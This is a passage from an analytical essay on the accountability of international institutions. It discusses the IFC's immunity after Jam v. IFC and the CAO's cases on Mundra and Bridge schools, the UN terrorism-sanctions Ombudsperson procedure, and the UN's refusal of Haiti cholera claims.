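The IFC warned that, without absolute immunity, one member country's courts could second-guess the members' collective decisions, and damages would use up money meant for development. It argued that development banks would be more exposed to lawsuits than governments because lending is their main business. Roberts thought these fears exaggerated. He wrote that the 1945 Act sets only a default, and that an organisation's founding charter can give it fuller protection. The IMF's charter does so, and a separate convention protects the UN, but the IFC's charter does not grant absolute immunity.

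Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought the words could have either meaning, so he looked to Congress's purpose in 1945, which was to give the new postwar organisations the broad immunity they expected so that they would work from the United States. Much of that work was commercial in form; the UN's relief agency for liberated Europe, for example, had to buy food and arrange transport. Breyer feared that the ruling would expose such bodies to lawsuits over their core functions. His historical argument is serious, but the majority opinion already contained a limit that protected the IFC in this case. Roberts noted that a suit falls outside the commercial exception if its "gravamen", or core, is wrongful activity abroad.

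### Why the plaintiffs still lost

The case went back to the trial court in Washington, which dismissed it again in February 2020. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). The plaintiffs had relied on two parts of the commercial exception. One covers suits "based upon" commercial activity that a foreign government carries on in the United States, and the other covers suits based upon an act in the United States connected with commercial activity elsewhere. Both require the court to decide what a suit is based upon.

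Two Supreme Court precedents guided the judges. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a man recruited in the United States to work in a Saudi state hospital claimed that the Saudi authorities had tortured him after he reported safety defects. In *OBB Personenverkehr AG v. Sachs* (2015), a traveller who had bought a rail pass from an American agent was injured by a state-owned train in Austria. Both plaintiffs said they should have been warned, which placed part of the alleged wrong in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected both suits because each was essentially about what had happened abroad.

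The appeals court reasoned the same way about Mundra. The plaintiffs blamed decisions made in Washington to release money and neglect supervision. But Judge Judith Rogers wrote that there would have been nothing wrong with lending the money if the plant had not operated as it did in India. The court reached the same result even on the assumption that nobody would have built the plant without the IFC's loan. It applied this reasoning to every claim, including breach of contract.

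The plaintiffs replied that the court should consider only the defendant's own conduct. The IFC had approved, paid out and supervised the loan in Washington, but it had not run the power plant. Rogers answered that under the statute the court must determine what the case is based upon, which can include the conduct of a third party such as Coastal Gujarat. She added that the court was ruling only on this complaint and was not requiring a defendant to commit the last harmful act.

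The plaintiffs had the better account of how a lender does harm. Lenders act through approvals, payments and supervision, usually at headquarters, while the resulting smoke and warm water affect people elsewhere. If immunity depends on the place of injury, people living near a project abroad will almost always lose. EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court*, a commentary on the 2020 ruling, concluded that the trial court's test would seem to lift immunity only where all the conduct took place in the United States. The appeals court worded its ruling more cautiously but gave no example of a claim by people in the Mundra families' position that would succeed. A Washington supplier suing the IFC over an unpaid bill would have a much better chance, so the 2019 decision did more for people who do business with the IFC in America than for those its loans harm abroad.

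In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. No judge had decided whether the IFC was negligent.

### The delayed report and the closing of the case

CAO finished a draft of its last monitoring report in early 2019 but held it back because of the lawsuit. It published the report in September 2025, three years after the litigation ended. The Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian campaign group, argues that the withheld findings could have been crucial evidence that the IFC had still not corrected its failures. The findings would have strengthened the negligence claim, but the plaintiffs lost on the question of where the wrong took place, and more proof that staff in Washington failed to act would probably not have changed that. The delay is still hard to justify, because directors, journalists and the families could all have used the report while the IFC's last efforts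 were recent, and after 2022 there was no litigation left to protect.

CAO had also been unable to visit the site in 2017 and 2018 because the Indian government did not give permission. When its team visited in March 2025, people reported smaller catches, salty drinking water, breathing problems and land lost to the sea. CAO attributed most of the complaints to the combined effects of industry in the area, which includes another large coal plant and a major port. It thought the IFC-financed plant was the likely cause of several problems, including heavy erosion near the outfall, young fish killed at the water intake, and rashes on people who touched the discharged water. It named known solutions, such as a cooling system that reuses its water, but had nobody to direct them to. CAO closed the case on 2 October 2025 because the IFC no longer had a commercial relationship with the company and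 had done nothing since 2018, although CAO's guidelines had provided for monitoring until it was assured that the IFC was dealing with the breaches.

EarthRights (2025), an American group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, said the closure confirmed that the IFC would do nothing to repair the harm. In the Bretton Woods Project's *CAO closure of Tata Mundra case sends chilling message to project-affected communities* (2025), Joe Athialy of the Centre for Financial Accountability accused CAO of rewarding the IFC for breaking its own policies. Keeping the file open would have had little effect on the IFC, since seven years of monitoring after the repayment had produced no action. The stronger criticism is that the closure ended the last formal process in which the IFC had to account for Mundra.

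### Child sexual abuse at Bridge schools in Kenya

CAO's power to open cases on its own initiative mattered most in its investigation of child sexual abuse at Bridge International Academies, because abused children are among the people least likely to write to an office in Washington. Bridge is a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya in which the IFC had bought shares. CAO opened the case in September 2020. In October 2023 it also accepted four complaints about Learn Capital, an investment fund that had put money into Bridge.

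Edwards (2023) reported in *What World Bank reforms mean for its watchdog* that a media investigation had accused the IFC of trying to hinder CAO's work, and that other stories alleged it had ignored cases of abuse. These press allegations do not establish what any official did, but they point to a risk that remains even when an office reports to the board, since management holds the evidence and can slow an investigation without refusing to cooperate.

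By the time the IFC published its action plan in March 2024, it had sold its shares and could no longer press the company as a shareholder. The plan committed the IFC to funding support for survivors itself, which it had not done at Mundra. Even if delivered promptly, that support would reach children abused before 2020 years after the abuse. Two years later the task force listed the plan as still under way, with CAO monitoring it. The listing does not give the number of survivors helped or the sum paid, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the IFC has delivered the support it promised.

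### Leverage after the IFC has left

The Mundra and Bridge cases raise the question of what the IFC owes people harmed by a project once it has sold its shares or the company has repaid its loan. While it is still an investor, the IFC can insist that the company deal with the harm. Under the Mundra contract, it could withdraw financial support if the company broke the environmental and social plan. That threat weakens once the company has received all the money and disappears when the loan is repaid. A company can choose when to repay, and Coastal Gujarat repaid early, while CAO was still monitoring the breaches.

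Exit only partly explains Mundra, however, because the IFC had some leverage there and made little use of it. Nearly five years passed between the audit and the repayment, and the IFC spent them on studies. It had also obtained voluntary commitments from the company that offered a basis for continued monitoring after the loan ended, but it did not follow them up.

Policy has since begun to change. In 2024 the IFC published an approach to "responsible exit". In 2025 it and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency issued an interim framework for remedial action when projects they support have harmed people, which the IFC is now trying out. The hardest question is whether the IFC must act by itself, and pay, when a former client will not. The task force expects the two policies and the decisions on Bridge to narrow the disagreement between the IFC and CAO on this question, but not to end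 it.

The IFC has reasonable grounds for caution, because if it always paid, companies would have less reason to repair their own damage, and money for new projects would go to the failures of old ones. But the IFC profits from its investments and chooses its clients, and CAO's findings concern the IFC's own breaches, which a client's departure does not undo. A workable rule could tie the IFC's contribution to its share of the fault and require it to set money aside before it exits an investment. Without such a rule, the framework will depend on management's goodwill in each case, and after *Jam* the people affected would probably find no American court willing to review the decision.

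### Satisfaction among people who reach mediation

CAO's mediation has a better reputation than its compliance work. In its internal surveys from 2017 to 2024, which cover 23 mediated cases, participants rated the process and the outcome on a ten-point scale. Companies and community members both gave scores of roughly 7 to 8, while non-governmental organisations that had brought complaints gave roughly 5 to 7. The similar scores from companies and community members are encouraging, because a process that simply served the companies would probably have left community members less happy. One possible explanation for the NGOs' lower scores is that they may compare a settlement with what the standards required, or with what other communities obtained, while a family may compare it with having nothing.

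But these are the views of people who got far into the process. They had learned that the IFC had money in the project and that CAO existed, and they had filed a complaint that CAO accepted. The company had also agreed to talk, which the most hostile companies are least likely to do. The 23 cases over eight years average about three a year, at an institution that invests tens of billions of dollars.

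Such figures cover only mediated cases, so they leave out the Mundra families, who turned down mediation, and the children at Bridge, whose case CAO investigated. They also leave out people who never heard of CAO or who feared losing their jobs if they complained. A high average among mediated cases is therefore compatible with almost any level of unaddressed harm elsewhere. To learn how well the system serves people affected by the IFC's investments, someone would have to survey households around a sample of its projects, including projects that drew no complaints, and ask whether they had suffered harm, whether they knew where to complain, and what happened if they tried.

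## The UN terrorism sanctions list and its Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council can harm a person by putting him on its terrorism sanctions list. The 1267 Committee, made up of the Council's fifteen members and named after the 1999 resolution that created it, lists people and organisations that it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State. Every UN member must freeze the assets of everyone on the list, bar them from entering or crossing its territory, and stop others from supplying them with weapons. The freeze also covers future income, because nobody may pay a listed person. Governments can release money for food, rent and lawyers after notifying the committee.

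These measures can leave someone stranded abroad. The committee listed Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian, in 2006 while he was in Sudan. He later lived in Canada's embassy in Khartoum for more than a year, until 2009, when a Canadian judge ordered the government to bring him back. The judge compared his position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*.

A government proposes a name and gives its reasons, some of which it may keep secret. If no member of the committee objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list. The other members usually have to take the underlying intelligence on trust. The target gets no warning, because he could use it to move his money. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who later reviewed these listings as the UN's Ombudsperson, accepted in his *Open Briefing to Member States* (2022) that there is no due process at this stage. He measured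 the system against four rights that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan named in 2006: to be informed, to be heard, to have an effective review, and to have the Council re-examine the sanctions periodically.

A listed person cannot sue the Security Council, which shares the UN's immunity, but he can sue whoever enforces the Council's decision against him. In Europe, that is usually the European Union.

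### The Kadi judgments

The UN added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, to the list in October 2001. The EU copied his name into a regulation that froze his money in every member state. He asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation because nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. The lower court refused in 2005, reasoning that reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council's decisions, and that it could check those only against the few rules of international law that bind even the Council.

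The European Court of Justice reversed that ruling in September 2008. It held that EU courts must test every EU measure against fundamental rights, including those that carry out Security Council resolutions. The judges reviewed only the EU regulation, so they claimed no power over the UN. They found that the EU had breached Kadi's rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property, and gave it three months to correct this before the freeze lapsed.

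After the judgment, the UN Charter still obliged European governments to freeze Kadi's money, but EU law forbade them to do so without a fair procedure. If the courts kept striking down freezes, listed people could bank in any of the EU's 27 member states, and the sanctions would be much less useful to the United States and the other governments that relied on them.

The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the EU's list. He sued again. In December 2009 the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in resolution 1904. The Charity & Security Network, a group concerned with how security rules affect charities, attributes this to complaints about the lack of due process. The Ombudsperson could collect information and report on a petition but could not recommend an outcome, and the committee still needed consensus to remove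 a name. When the EU's General Court ruled for Kadi in September 2010, it observed that the new office had not changed the consensus requirement and that no independent body decided these cases.

In June 2011, the Council's resolution 1989 let the Ombudsperson make recommendations and reversed the burden of consensus, so that the committee had to agree to keep a name on the list rather than to remove it. This dealt with the defect that the General Court had singled out nine months earlier. Switzerland and other like-minded governments had also lobbied for better procedures, so the courts were not the only influence. Still, the sequence fits the idea of an outside lever well. The judges could not order the Council to do anything, but they could make its sanctions unenforceable in a large part of the world economy.

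The first Ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. At a press conference reproduced by the Brazilian site Investidura, reporters suggested that even the strengthened office would probably not satisfy European courts. She would not predict the courts' view, but said she meant to use her powers "as aggressively as she could". After she reviewed Kadi's case, the committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after he was listed. The European Court of Justice still did not defer to the UN's procedure in its second judgment, in July 2013. It held that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a solid factual basis, and that the authorities must supply the evidence if the person contests it. One of the reasons against Kadi was too vague, and nobody had produced evidence for the others.

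### From petition to report

A listed person starts by sending the Ombudsperson a petition. It has no strict form and does not require a lawyer, but anyone the committee has already refused must offer new information. The Ombudsperson then has four months, with a possible extension of two, to ask governments for what they know, including the committee's members, the state that proposed the listing, and the states where the petitioner lives and holds citizenship. The Monitoring Team, a group of experts who advise the committee, also provides information.

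The dialogue phase lasts two months, and the Ombudsperson can extend it by two more. During this phase the Ombudsperson tells the petitioner as much of the case against him as confidentiality allows, puts questions to him and passes on his answers. The Ombudsperson usually travels to interview him, since Malanjum considers a face-to-face meeting essential for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. In one recent case security conditions prevented direct contact, so the Ombudsperson spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead.

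The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report for the committee, setting out the information, the arguments on each side and a recommendation. The test is whether there is enough information to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today. This is a lower standard than criminal courts apply, and Malanjum justified it by arguing that sanctions are preventive. In his *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024), he stressed that he does not review the original decision and is not bound by what national courts have found. A petitioner who succeeds therefore regains access to his bank account, but receives no finding that the committee wronged him and no compensation for the lost years.

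The dates that Malanjum published for three recent petitions show how long this takes.

| Stage | Yassine Chekkouri | Lionel Dumont | Case 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition sent to the committee | 23 June 2023 | 28 December 2023 | 12 February 2024 |
| Information gathering ended | 23 December 2023 | 28 June 2024 | 12 August 2024 |
| Report submitted | 23 April 2024 | 28 October 2024 | 12 December 2024 |
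| Report presented in person | 21 June 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 |
| Decision | Delisted 23 August 2024 | Delisted 21 February 2025 | Refused 7 March 2025 |

Each petition took more than a year. Case 111 has no name because the UN publishes only the names of petitioners who succeed.

### The decision rule

If the Ombudsperson advises keeping a name on the list, it stays there unless a committee member proposes removing it and every member agrees.

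If the Ombudsperson advises delisting, the sanctions end automatically 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree within that time to keep the name. If they don't agree, any member can ask the committee's chair to refer the case to the Security Council, which then has 60 days to decide. The sanctions stay in force in the meantime. The same fifteen states sit on both bodies, but each of the five permanent members has a veto in the Council, so any one of them could block a decision to delist.

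The table reflects this rule. The committee refused case 111 on the day Malanjum presented his report, as it did in two other recent refusals. Dumont came off the list 60 days after the presentation, and Chekkouri after 63. Members who disliked the recommendation could let the deadline pass without voting for it or defending it at home, which is much easier for a government than voting to lift sanctions on a terrorism suspect. But the petitioner remains under sanctions for two more months after the committee hears the recommendation.

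As far as the published record shows, the committee has never overturned a recommendation to delist. Malanjum told member states in November 2022 that the committee had never agreed to keep a name against such advice and that nobody had ever referred a case to the Council. According to the office's UN website, no recommendation had been overturned as of 2024, and according to Malanjum's later reports, which run to March 2025, every outcome followed his advice.

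That record may show that the rule works, because overriding the Ombudsperson would take either unanimity or a public dispute in the Council. But the Ombudsperson, knowing that a permanent member can force a referral, may also avoid recommendations that would provoke one. The reports that could settle the matter are confidential. The office's early results count against the second explanation, since an office avoiding conflict would be unlikely to side with more than three-quarters of the people who came to it.

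### The record

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, and the committee had decided 102 of them through the full procedure, granting 71 and refusing 31. Lawyers assisted 64 of the 111 petitioners. Malanjum had received no new petitions in the previous six months. His next report, the *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (2025), gives totals of 112 accepted and 105 decided, with 72 granted and 33 refused. The office therefore accepted only one new petition in a year.

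A success rate of nearly 70 per cent is high for any complaints body, but the rate has fallen steeply. Earlier figures from the United Nations (2018, 2021) make it possible to split the total by period.

| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| August 2018 to late 2021 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Late 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 10 | 41% |

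The most likely explanation is that the weakest listings were challenged first. The committee added many names in the months after September 2001, often on little evidence, and the people with the strongest cases had good reason to petition early. Later petitioners include people whom the committee has already refused. But the Ombudspersons may also have become stricter, or states may have become better at defending their listings. The numbers are too small and the reports too secret for outsiders to tell.

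The office consists of the Ombudsperson and two staff, and the committee has decided about seven of its cases a year. That scale suits a list of a few hundred names but would be too small for a system that makes decisions about thousands.

### People on other lists

The Ombudsperson serves only this list. People under the UN's other sanctions, such as those on Libya or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, apply to the focal point, an office in the UN Secretariat that the Council set up in 2006. The focal point passes a request to the governments concerned and then to the relevant committee. It makes no recommendation, and a committee removes a name only if all its members agree. One hostile government on a committee can therefore keep a person under sanctions indefinitely, whereas on the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list it would have to take its objection to the Council. In resolution 2744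 of July 2024, the Council widened the focal point's role in collecting information and dealing with petitioners but left the decision with the committees.

By 5 March 2024 the focal point had received 124 requests and processed 116, according to the United Nations (2024). Some people have applied two or three times. The Taliban list allows the most direct comparison between the focal point and the Ombudsperson. Until June 2011 the Taliban and Al-Qaida shared a list, and anyone on it could go to the Ombudsperson. On the day the Council strengthened the Ombudsperson's office, it also moved the Taliban names to a separate list, and people on that list have to use the focal point. The focal point had received only four requests about that list by 2024. The Council wanted to be able to offer delisting in talks with the Taliban, and an independent reviewer would have taken away its control over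 that decision.

The Ombudsperson also has no power over national sanctions lists, so the office Prost built cannot help her challenge her US listing. She became a judge at the International Criminal Court in 2018. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned her for a ruling that authorised an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan, according to Global Sanctions' *US sanctions ICC judges including former UN sanctions Ombudsperson Kimberley Prost* (2025).

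### What governments disclose

The Ombudsperson can ask governments for evidence but cannot demand it. In the two cases that closed in the half-year to September 2024, seven states did not reply. Some of the states that had proposed listings sent detailed information, while others only stated a position. Malanjum wrote that the Monitoring Team's contributions to the four cases then open were "not extensive". Twenty-two agreements or arrangements allow the Ombudsperson to see classified material, but many of the states relevant to a given case have not signed one, and there is little time to negotiate one after a case has started.

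A government's failure to provide information does not necessarily hurt the petitioner. Malanjum held that once a petitioner has answered the published reasons, the states that want him listed must supply further information. If they send nothing, Malanjum's report rests on what he already has, which may not be enough to justify the listing. Selective disclosure is the greater danger, because a state can hand over the intelligence that incriminates someone and withhold whatever weakens it, and the Ombudsperson has no means of finding the rest. The petitioner may not know exactly what the state has said, so he cannot help much. The US Data Protection Review Court, which hears foreigners' complaints about surveillance, has similar difficulties with secret evidence.

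The Council improved one part of this in June 2024 with resolution 2734, which gives petitioners the comprehensive report, redacted for security, instead of a summary of the reasons for the outcome. Malanjum also wanted to publish redacted reports when the committee had delisted someone, so that others could follow the office's reasoning, but he acknowledged that states might share less information if they expected publication. He also proposed correcting the published reasons for a listing after each review, which would help people who petition again, but this had not become regular practice either.

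### Malanjum's complaint about independence

In November 2023 Malanjum told the committee that his office was not independent enough. In *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum* (2023) he explained that the UN classes the Ombudsperson as a consultant. Its guidelines for consultants put him under the "overall management" of the Secretariat's political department, which also assesses whether he is fit to continue. Although he had a fixed term in principle, the UN gave him a series of contracts of varying length with no promise of another. The department also had to approve his travel, and he had no authority over the two staff, who belonged to the department. His work included travelling to interview terrorism suspects, but he had no UN travel document, which some states require before they recognise UN immunity.

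The Ombudsperson depended on repeated renewal by the UN while acting as a check on its most powerful body, the Security Council. The head of the World Bank Group's new complaints office, by contrast, cannot be reappointed.

Malanjum added that nobody had ever tried to influence his recommendations. The informal arrangements that protected him had worked, but they depended on the goodwill of the officials in office at the time. In September 2024 he reported that the Secretariat was increasingly letting him manage his staff but that the structural problem remained.

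Then money ran short across the UN. The Secretariat told him it could not pay for a trip to interview a petitioner, so he cancelled the interviews and missed his deadline. The committee granted an exceptional two-month extension, and he made the trip later. He thought the delay had not made the procedure unfair, but warned against treating it as a precedent. Slow translation also delayed the acceptance of petitions and the committee's consideration of reports. His own contracts became less certain because the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. On 4 March 2025 he submitted his resignation, effective 1 October. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) had reappointed him until February 2027, the longest service the rules allow. He did not publicly link his departure to the contracts.

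### Listed people who do not apply

Malanjum thought that many listed people did not know his office existed, and that this might explain the small number of petitions. Governments are supposed to tell their nationals about a listing and how to challenge it, but several that he met, especially in South-East Asia, knew little about the procedure. He published a booklet, gave talks to lawyers and human rights bodies in the region, and looked for lawyers who would represent petitioners without charge. The office accepted one petition in the following six months, which suggests that these efforts had little immediate effect, although they may take years to reach people.

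Some people on the list could not have applied in any case. On 21 May 2026 the committee removed seven entries, several of them for people reportedly dead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). One was Mustafa Hajji Muhammad Khan, an Al-Qaida courier whom a drone strike had reportedly killed in October 2012. The committee had reviewed his entry in 2021 and kept it. His case casts doubt on the periodic re-examination that Annan asked for. If the committee can keep a man on the list for more than thirteen years after his reported death, living people who never petition can hardly rely on its reviews to correct a mistake.

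### The office as an alternative to a court

The legal scholar Andrej Lang defends the office as an alternative to adjudication in *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* (2023), a case study in the American Society of International Law's journal. Kadi's history supports his view. Kadi won in the European Court of Justice in 2008, but the EU listed him again within three months. He won in the General Court in 2010 but remained on the UN list. The EU courts could not have freed his money outside the EU. The committee's decision after Prost's review ended his sanctions everywhere, before the second round of litigation was over.

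An Ombudsperson can also visit an intelligence service or interview a petitioner in prison, which judges in Luxembourg cannot easily do. Governments that would refuse to hand secrets to a foreign court have signed arrangements with the office. No permanent member of the Security Council seems likely to accept a court with power over the Council's sanctions, so a realistic comparison is between the Ombudsperson and the focal point.

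But courts made this alternative possible, and it would probably be less effective without them. Malanjum cited a 2016 ruling of the EU's General Court, in Mohamed Al-Ghabra's case against the Commission, as recognizing that the Ombudsperson is the proper place for delisting requests. He told the committee that it would be a shame to lose this recognition because of the weaknesses in his contract. This was a shrewd appeal to the Council's interests, but it also exposes a difficulty in Lang's position. As European judges leave more of these cases to the Ombudsperson, the Council has less to fear from the courts and less reason to protect the office's independence. Malanjum cited Lang's article as evidence that academics had already raised the problem of the contracts and the impression they create.

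### A new Ombudsperson and a committee without a chair

Malanjum had given almost seven months' notice so that the UN could avoid a gap. The post had previously been vacant for most of a year. Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council’s Ombudsperson* (2022) gives 2017 as the end of the second Ombudsperson's term and 2018 as the start of the third's. The office has no deputy who could finish a case. Malanjum's successor is Vera Ngassa, a Cameroonian judge. The Sun Newspaper's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson* describes her appointment as a personal triumph and an affirmation of African excellence.

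The committee she reports to has had no chair in 2026. Under the Security Council's working methods, members should try to agree by 1 October on who will lead its sanctions committees the following year, and all fifteen must consent. They have not agreed for 2026 because of a dispute over the committee on Iran, whose sanctions Britain, France and Germany moved to restore in 2025 and which Russia and China consider to have ended. Gungor (2026) reported in *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council* that Shamala Kandiah Thompson, who heads the research organisation Security Council Report, called it the longest such delay since the practice began in 1979. She suggested that the Council fill the uncontested posts and leave the disputed ones for later.

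Instead, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency has been acting as caretaker (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). In February the president signed a letter on the 1267 Committee's behalf "acting in the absence of a Chair". By 17 September the members had still not agreed, and the Iran committee could do no work (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

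The 1267 Committee has kept working, as its removals in May show. In February it also delisted Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group that had overthrown the Syrian government and whose leader had become the country's president. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* reproduced the group's entry, which still described it as aligned with Al-Qaida. The committee reached consensus because governments wanted to deal with Syria's new rulers. An ordinary petitioner has no such backing and depends on the procedure. Someone has to put the Ombudsperson's report on the agenda, because the 60 days begin only when the committee has finished considering it. A caretaker who changes every month can do this, and the committee decided case 111 in early 2025 before it had a chair for that year. But a member who wanted to delay a delisting would find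 it easier with no permanent chair.

The Ombudsperson's mandate runs until 17 June 2027. The sanctions have no end date, so if the Council failed to renew the mandate, people would stay on the list with no office to review their cases. Any permanent member could veto the renewal. Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Iran panel in September 2026. Those panels investigated governments that the two states wanted to shield, whereas the Ombudsperson deals with people whom few governments care to defend or would go to great lengths to pursue. The Council has renewed the Ombudsperson's mandate every time it has come up.

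## The Haiti cholera epidemic and the UN's immunity

People on the Security Council's terrorism list could at least sue the European authorities that froze their money. Victims of UN field operations have no intermediary to sue, because the UN itself causes the harm and is legally immune. The gravest case was in Haiti, where UN peacekeepers introduced cholera in October 2010, nine months after a catastrophic earthquake.

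The UN force, known by its French initials as MINUSTAH, had been in Haiti since 2004. On 9, 12 and 16 October 2010, Nepalese soldiers arrived at its camp in Meille, a village on a stream that feeds the Artibonite, the country's longest river. Cholera had broken out in Kathmandu the month before. The Nepalese army's chief medical officer told the BBC that nobody had tested the soldiers' stools before they left.

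### From the camp to the river

Piarroux, Barrais and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Cholera Epidemic, Haiti*, reconstructed the first weeks from daily case counts and field visits. The first patients to reach hospital were a family from Meille, and investigators dated the start of the epidemic to 14 October. Five days later they found ten more cases in the sixteen houses around the family's home. They saw a pipe discharging sewage from the UN camp into the water that villagers used for drinking and cooking.

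*Extreme poverty and human rights* (2016), a report Philip Alston wrote as an independent expert for the UN Human Rights Council, describes a second discharge that later investigations found. On 16 or 17 October a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks, found the disposal pit full, and dumped the load where much of it ran into the stream. The dumping came too late to explain the first cases in Meille, which the pipe could account for, but it fits what happened downstream. On 19 October people began falling ill almost simultaneously in seven districts along the lower Artibonite. Less than 48 hours after the first alert, health workers there had counted 3,020 cases and 129 deaths.

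This pattern suggested that water had spread the disease. Piarroux and his colleagues found that being downstream of Meille raised a district's risk almost fivefold (with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 16 times), while distance from the first outbreak made no difference. If travellers had carried the disease by road, the nearest places should have suffered most. Camps for people displaced by the earthquake had few cases, which is evidence against the earthquake having caused the epidemic. The team also calculated that contaminating a river of that size for three hours would take at least a hundred trillion bacteria, roughly the number in a cubic metre of cholera patients' diarrhoea, and concluded that soldiers in the UN camp must have been ill.

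Genome comparison made it very unlikely that the bacteria already lived in Haitian waters and had multiplied because of unusual weather, as some scientists thought. Strains from Haiti and a group of strains from Nepal differed by only one or two base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, according to *Molecular Insights Into the Evolutionary Pathway of Vibrio cholerae O1*. *Molecular tools in understanding the evolution of Vibrio cholerae* records one group's view that the strain could have come from elsewhere in South Asia. *Travel-Associated Vibrio cholerae O1 El Tor, Russia* describes an Indian sample that resembled the Haitian strain more closely than one of the Nepalese samples did, but cautions against reading much into a single sample. Genetics alone could not have identified the camp, but no rival explanation accounts for both the genetic evidence and the date and place of the first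 cases.

The UN's own expert panel, appointed by Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon in January 2011, reached nearly the same conclusion that May. It traced the epidemic to human contamination of the stream with a South Asian strain. But it added that poor sanitation and health care had let the disease spread, and that the outbreak was "not the fault of, or deliberate action of, a group or individual". In 2013 the panel's members wrote that people associated with the camp were the most likely source. They defended the finding of no fault by saying they did not feel anyone had introduced cholera deliberately. As Alston points out, this does not address the victims' allegation, which was negligence. UN officials nevertheless quoted the finding for years.

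By January 2017 Haiti's health ministry had recorded about 805,000 cases and 9,483 deaths, according to *The United Nations Material Assistance to Survivors of Cholera in Haiti*. Nearly 7,000 of those deaths occurred in the first year. The true toll is probably higher, since many people died at home. In one mountain district that Piarroux's team visited, 41 patients had died in hospital and 110 outside it.

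### The duty to settle claims

Two provisions of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations govern such cases. Section 2 gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives it in a particular case. Section 29 provides that the UN "shall make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of disputes of a private-law character, the kind one person or company might have with another. Alston argues that the two provisions belong together because nobody could defend absolute immunity that left injured people with no remedy.

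The UN's agreement with Haiti on the status of the force was more specific. It provided for a standing claims commission to decide outsiders' claims for "personal injury, illness or death" arising from MINUSTAH. The UN never set one up. In practice, peacekeeping missions settle most claims, such as those from road accidents, by private agreement. In 1998, the General Assembly limited what they pay. Compensation follows local standards, cannot exceed $50,000 for an injury, illness or death, and excludes non-economic loss. The Assembly accepted, however, that the UN could not limit its liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

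### "Not receivable"

On 3 November 2011 lawyers from the Institute for Justice and Democracy in Haiti, a group based in Boston, filed a petition with MINUSTAH for about 5,000 victims. They asked for a fair hearing, compensation, measures to prevent further harm, and a public apology that acknowledged responsibility. In February 2013 Patricia O'Brien, the UN's chief lawyer, replied that the claims were "not receivable" under section 29, because considering them "would necessarily include a review of political and policy matters". The lawyers proposed mediation, or at least a meeting. She refused both in July for the same reason.

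Alston found this reasoning wholly unconvincing. The victims alleged that the UN had failed to screen its soldiers, treat its sewage, test the water or act promptly once people fell ill. Any company that runs a large site owes its neighbours similar duties, and the UN routinely handles negligence claims over traffic accidents. In 1995 the Secretary-General had described political claims as grievances about decisions of bodies such as the Security Council, and the victims were not challenging any such decision. Deciding their claims might well mean examining the UN's waste-management policy, but Alston argued that if that were enough to make a claim political, it would be effectively impossible to claim damages from the UN.

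The UN cited earlier refusals in its defence. It had rejected claims that its peacekeepers failed to protect victims of the Rwandan genocide and the people of Srebrenica in Bosnia. Those cases differ from Haiti's because they concerned military judgments at the centre of a mission's mandate. A third refusal, of damages for lead poisoning in camps that the UN ran for displaced people in Kosovo, is harder to distinguish. Alston tentatively suggested that the UN had been acting as Kosovo's interim government and that the contamination was there before it arrived. A human rights panel created by the UN later found the mission responsible for irreversible harm to the children who complained.

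The refusal also broke with the UN's usual practice. Bruce Rashkow spent about ten years running the UN legal office that handled such claims, and *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* quotes him as saying he recalled no earlier use of the formula. The UN never published the legal opinion behind its position. Several sources suggested to Alston that the UN's lawyers had first given different advice, but he could not confirm this.

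### Georges v. United Nations

In October 2013, the victims' lawyers then filed a class action in the federal court in New York, where the UN has its headquarters. The UN did not appear, but the US government asked the judge on its behalf to dismiss the case.

The plaintiffs argued mainly that the Convention was a bargain in which governments gave up their courts' power over the UN and the UN promised in return to settle private claims some other way. Because the UN had refused to do so for the cholera victims, they said, it could no longer claim immunity from their suit. Judge J. Paul Oetken, in his *Opinion and Order* (2015), accepted that the word "shall" in section 29 might create an enforceable duty. But the 2010 ruling in *Brzak v. United Nations*, whose plaintiffs had called the UN's internal procedures inadequate, bound him to treat the immunity as absolute without an express waiver,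 so he dismissed the case.

The plaintiffs appealed, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Georges v. United Nations* on 18 August 2016. Judge José Cabranes considered two forms of the bargain argument.

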